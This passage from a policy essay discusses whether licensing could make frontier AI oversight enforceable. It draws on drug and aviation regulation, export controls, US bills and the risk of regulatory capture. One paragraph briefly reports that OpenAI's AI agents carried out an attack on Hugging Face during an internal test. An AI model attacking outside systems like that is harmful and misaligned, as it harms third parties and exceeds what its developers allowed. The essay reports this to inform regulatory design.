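Close access creates a risk of capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found in 2009 that its staff had often deferred to the banks. To guard against capture, the US nuclear regulator usually limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators could rotate sooner, though each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems.

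Staff who move between assessors and developers pose a similar problem. Ball suggests requiring staff at private governance bodies to sell their shares in AI companies, capping the proportion who come from the industry and keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards. OpenAI's agreements include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But the public also needs evaluators not to go easy on a future employer, and a rule written to stop them taking a developer's secrets to a rival may not prevent that.

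The developer's employees need protection as well. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will avoid evaluators. A law on independent assessment should therefore clearly specify what employees may tell an approved assessor and protect them from retaliation for doing so.

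## Would licensing make the division enforceable?

Even if an assessor reports that a model is too dangerous, the developer can release it unless somebody has the power to stop it. Licensing gives a regulator that power. It also changes what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

### Who has to prove what

Without licensing, a regulator that wants to stop a release has to show that the model is dangerous. Licensing moves the burden of proof to the developer, which can't release the model until it shows that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against release instead of in favour of it.

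Suppose 20 models are ready for release. Tests show that eight are safe and two are dangerous. The tests are inconclusive for the other ten, one of which is dangerous. A regulator that has to prove danger can stop only two models, so the public gets 17 safe models and one dangerous one. A regulator that licenses only models shown to be safe allows eight.

In the release example, a safe model was worth $10bn and a dangerous one cost $990bn. On those figures, a licensing system that blocked nine safe models and one dangerous one would cost the public $90bn and save it $990bn. If the dangerous model would have done less than $90bn of damage, licensing would have left the public worse off. The $90bn loss would be smaller if developers could later prove that the nine models were safe. They would have good reason to try, because they would lose money every week until they did.

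A law can also let the government stop a model but require the government to prove that the model is dangerous. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill of this kind among members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn of damage. Involving a judge protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials. But if independent evaluators couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, the department would have little evidence to give the judge, and all ten doubtful models would probably be released.

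### Company, training, internal use and release

A government could require permission at four different points, and each would prevent different harms.

| What needs a licence | Harms it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating as a frontier developer | Theft of models, sabotage by staff, neglect of safety procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| Starting a training run | Harm during training, or the creation of a model that the company can't control or protect | Abilities that nobody predicted |
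| Using a model inside the company | Attacks by AI agents during tests or research | Misuse by customers |
| Releasing a model to the public | Fraud, hacking and weapons misuse by customers | Anything that happens before release |

A licence for public release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test with an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, has a similar gap. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

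A licence for training comes early enough to prevent such attacks, but the assessor has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests introducing this licence in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment for each one, perhaps as a safety case. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval before starting, as researchers do for some dangerous biological experiments. At that point a developer could explain how it would protect the model from thieves, what abilities it expected and how it planned to test for them. Belfield adds a second check before release because the developer can't show what the model actually does until it has been trained.

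That second check matters most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. A developer can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but neither the developer nor a regulator can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for supervising the whole company. They note that a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, whereas a lapse at a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They think a frontier developer is more like the bank, because the safety of its models depends on how it guards, monitors and combines them. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1bn a year on AI research and development.

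A spending test also removes the need to predict which models will be dangerous. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property would give developers a reason not to look for one.

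They take no position on what duties should follow, so their argument doesn't support a company licence any more than it supports simple reporting. A company licence would be a clumsy way to deal with one bad model, because revoking it would also shut down all the company's harmless products.

### How medicines get approved

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug (Salvador, 2024, *Certified Safe*).

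The 1938 law still left part of the burden on the regulator. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly telling its manufacturer that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and stopped companies from selling a drug just because the FDA hadn't objected.

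The process now goes roughly like this:

1. Congress sets the standard. The company has to show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works.
2. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop them.
3. The company pays for the trials and runs them, usually in three phases with more patients each time.
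4. The company submits the data, and the FDA's own doctors and statisticians analyse them.
5. The FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.
6. The FDA approves the drug for stated uses or tells the company what is wrong with the application.
7. After approval, the company reports side effects. The FDA can require more studies or withdraw its approval.

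The drug company does nearly all the practical work but never decides whether its own evidence is good enough. The public roles are less separate, because the FDA makes a good deal of risk policy as well as assessing the risk. Congress didn't say how much harm is compatible with "safe", so the FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its side effects. It might approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill but reject a headache pill that did the same.

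AI regulators could copy this division of work more easily than they could copy drug trials. A drug trial measures benefits and harms in people who have the disease the drug is meant to treat. No trial could safely measure how often a frontier model causes a catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on indirect evidence.

### The two errors

A regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. Suppose the FDA takes an extra year over a drug that would save 5,000 lives a year, and also approves a drug that kills 500 people before anybody notices. The delay causes ten times as many deaths, but officials will probably get more blame for the 500, because those victims' families know which drug to blame, whereas nobody can say which of the patients who died waiting would have lived. Officials are also unlikely to get an award for approving a good drug a year early, whereas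 President Kennedy gave Kelsey one in 1962 for her work on thalidomide.

The release example, where society's limit was 1%, shows how much this could distort a decision. Suppose an official gets the full blame for any harm but feels only a tenth of the lost benefit. The official will act as if the benefit were $1bn, which gives a limit of 1 / (1 + 990), or about 0.1%. That is ten times too strict, whereas the developer in the same example was ten times too lax because bankruptcy capped its losses. The government can correct both by setting a limit in advance, provided the law also requires the official to license any model that meets it.

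Officials can also face pressure to approve products quickly. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. In frontier AI, those who lose most from delay include some of the world's richest companies, which can complain loudly and hire lobbyists. The people a future cyberattack would hurt don't know they would be its victims. An AI regulator could therefore be too lenient.

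### Who would do what

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, treated licensing as one option among several. They thought self-regulation would not be enough, and that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing and a way to enforce the standards. An authority could penalise companies that broke the standards, or it could license the release of frontier models and possibly their development.

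Salvador's plan is much more detailed. It borrows from the FAA's system for certifying aircraft and applies to models above a large threshold of computing power:

1. The regulator authorises the training run after checking the developer's timetable, its predictions of the model's abilities, and its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the requirements for a legal release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
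3. After training, the developer has to show through these experiments that the model complies.
4. The regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may release the model and what it must do afterwards.

The regulator writes the requirements during training, so it can still respond to surprises. The requirements come before the final tests, so neither side can easily adjust them to suit the results. As evidence for the FAA's system, Salvador cites a total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in 737 MAX aircraft that the FAA had certified. The process would protect the public much less if the AI regulator delegated its hardest findings to the developer.

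In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal plan that would not require a licence before every release. The plan would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100m on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, including when developers must stop. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should halt until they had settled it.

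Senior officials could order an immediate halt, including to a model's use inside the company, if they found a danger that the standards had not foreseen. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The plan therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer in a dispute about known safeguards and on the government in an emergency.

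ARI also distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually do some of the compliance checks, but ARI thinks the government should never delegate the judgment about the framework itself.

| Proposal | Sets acceptable risk | Assesses the risk | Manages the risk | Needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
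| Anderljung and colleagues | Standards that government, industry and others develop together | The developer, with scrutiny from outside experts | The developer | Release, and possibly development, if the government chooses licensing |
| Salvador | The regulator, through its list of requirements | The developer runs experiments and the regulator checks compliance | The developer | Training and release |
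| Belfield | The regulator | The developer, then outside assessors or government institutes | The developer | Eventually training and risky releases |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Left open | Left open | The developer | Left open |
| ARI | The regulator, within limits that Congress sets | Government examiners, perhaps later with private firms | The developer | Nothing routinely, but the government can order a halt |

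None of the plans would have officials run the safeguards. They differ mostly on whether a developer may go ahead while the regulator is undecided.

### Export controls as a substitute for a licence

No American law requires permission to release a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed something close to that requirement through export controls. On 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks and run infrastructure. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said that this should not become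 the long-term default.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now approves releases in practice. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration provides such approvals. The president's order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

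The episode showed that a government can stop a release within days and that developers will comply. But outsiders could not tell what limit officials were applying or how dangerous they thought the models were. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reports that four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) quotes a lawyer for a free-speech group asking, "What factors are they using?" The group considers developing and using AI to be expression protected by the First Amendment, so a licensing law could be challenged in court.

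By August the review process had rules, but they were classified, according to an Axios report cited in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for test questions about weapons, but much less for the level of risk the government will accept, because developers can't prove they meet a standard they haven't seen, and voters can't object to one.

### Bills in Congress

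By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would create a legal basis for such decisions.

| Bill or draft | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By withholding the approval that a release would need |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
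| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | A release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | Developers would have to submit models for testing before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators | A judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request |

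Of the first three bills, only MONITOR would create full licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, nonetheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because the government would set binding standards and test models itself before both internal use and public release. Under that bill, regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to measure a model against.

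The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness. An understaffed agency would let models through whenever it fell behind, and a developer could benefit from sending confusing evidence that slowed the review.

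Some members of Congress want to license companies as well. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan, which she had not introduced as a bill, would require an AI company worth at least $1bn to get approval from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress is a suitable body to set the limit on risk, but it is poorly placed to judge individual companies, which would have a strong incentive to win over its members.

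The elections of November 2026 improved the bills' prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a licensing bill, it would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. A veto is quite possible, since AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

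### No agreed test, and models that keep changing

Licensing depends on the regulator being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Salvador says the main obstacles to his plan include a lack of clear requirements and of reliable experiments to test them. If no test is good enough, a regulator must either refuse every model or approve some for reasons it can't defend.

The regulator could begin with narrower questions, such as whether skilled testers can get past a safeguard within a set time. It could also license a model in stages, as drug trials start with a few patients. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 10,000 days of use. If 1,000 approved customers each use the model for 30 days, there is a 95% chance that the fault will appear at least once. A limited release would be much less likely to reveal a danger that only a skilled terrorist could exploit, so the regulator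 would still need specialist tests.

A licence can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools after approval. The FDA faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how the company will test them. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

A frontier licence could work in the same way, but it would have to count small changes together, because the risk they add accumulates over many updates, as it does over many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for supervising the company also applies here, because inspectors who know how a developer handles updates are more likely to notice when it should have submitted one to the regulator.

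### Delay and the cost for smaller companies

If a developer updates a model every month and each review takes 30 days, every version reaches customers about a month late, including versions that fix faults or help network defenders. A regulator can reduce these delays by reviewing only important changes and by letting developers install urgent fixes before reporting them.

Drug regulation offers a better model for deadlines than the American AI Security Act. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to target review times. If it misses a target, people can see that it is late, but the drug isn't automatically approved.

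Licensing could also protect the largest developers from competition. If an application cost $20m, it would use 2% of a $1bn research budget but 20% of a $100m one. Critics have some reason to be suspicious, because staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Salvador notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported approval rules.

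Those companies may be sincere, and a spending threshold would exempt most of their smaller rivals anyway. But a cheap model can be dangerous, as o1-mini's performance suggested. A regulator could test some models below the threshold and require a licence only for those that showed worrying abilities, with help for small companies that couldn't afford to apply.

### Capture, favouritism and moving abroad

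A regulator that can hold back a product worth billions is an attractive target for capture. It could also abuse its power by punishing a company for its politics or helping a favourite to launch first. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it restricted the company's models. Officials had real concerns about hacking, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation, but their criteria were secret, which made retaliation hard to rule out.

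ARI would send the fees for private assessors through a fund that the regulator controls, rotate examiners between companies and restrict job moves between the companies and their overseers. A licensing law could add published criteria, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. Appeals should be open to people who object to an approval as well as to companies that object to a refusal. Otherwise, only companies would take the regulator to court, and its officials might learn to avoid lawsuits by approving applications.

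Developers might also move to a country without licensing, but a release licence can still apply to any model they sell to the public in the country they left, just as a foreign drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States. A training licence is easier to avoid by moving. To prevent this, Belfield proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting regulation, first within a country and later through an agreement among the countries that control the chip supply.

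This would work less well if developers needed fewer chips or bought them from countries outside the agreement. No national licence can stop criminals from using a model whose weights were published abroad. Licensing would still reduce the danger from the developers it covers. But a government that delayed its own companies for a month would have to consider what foreign models could already do.
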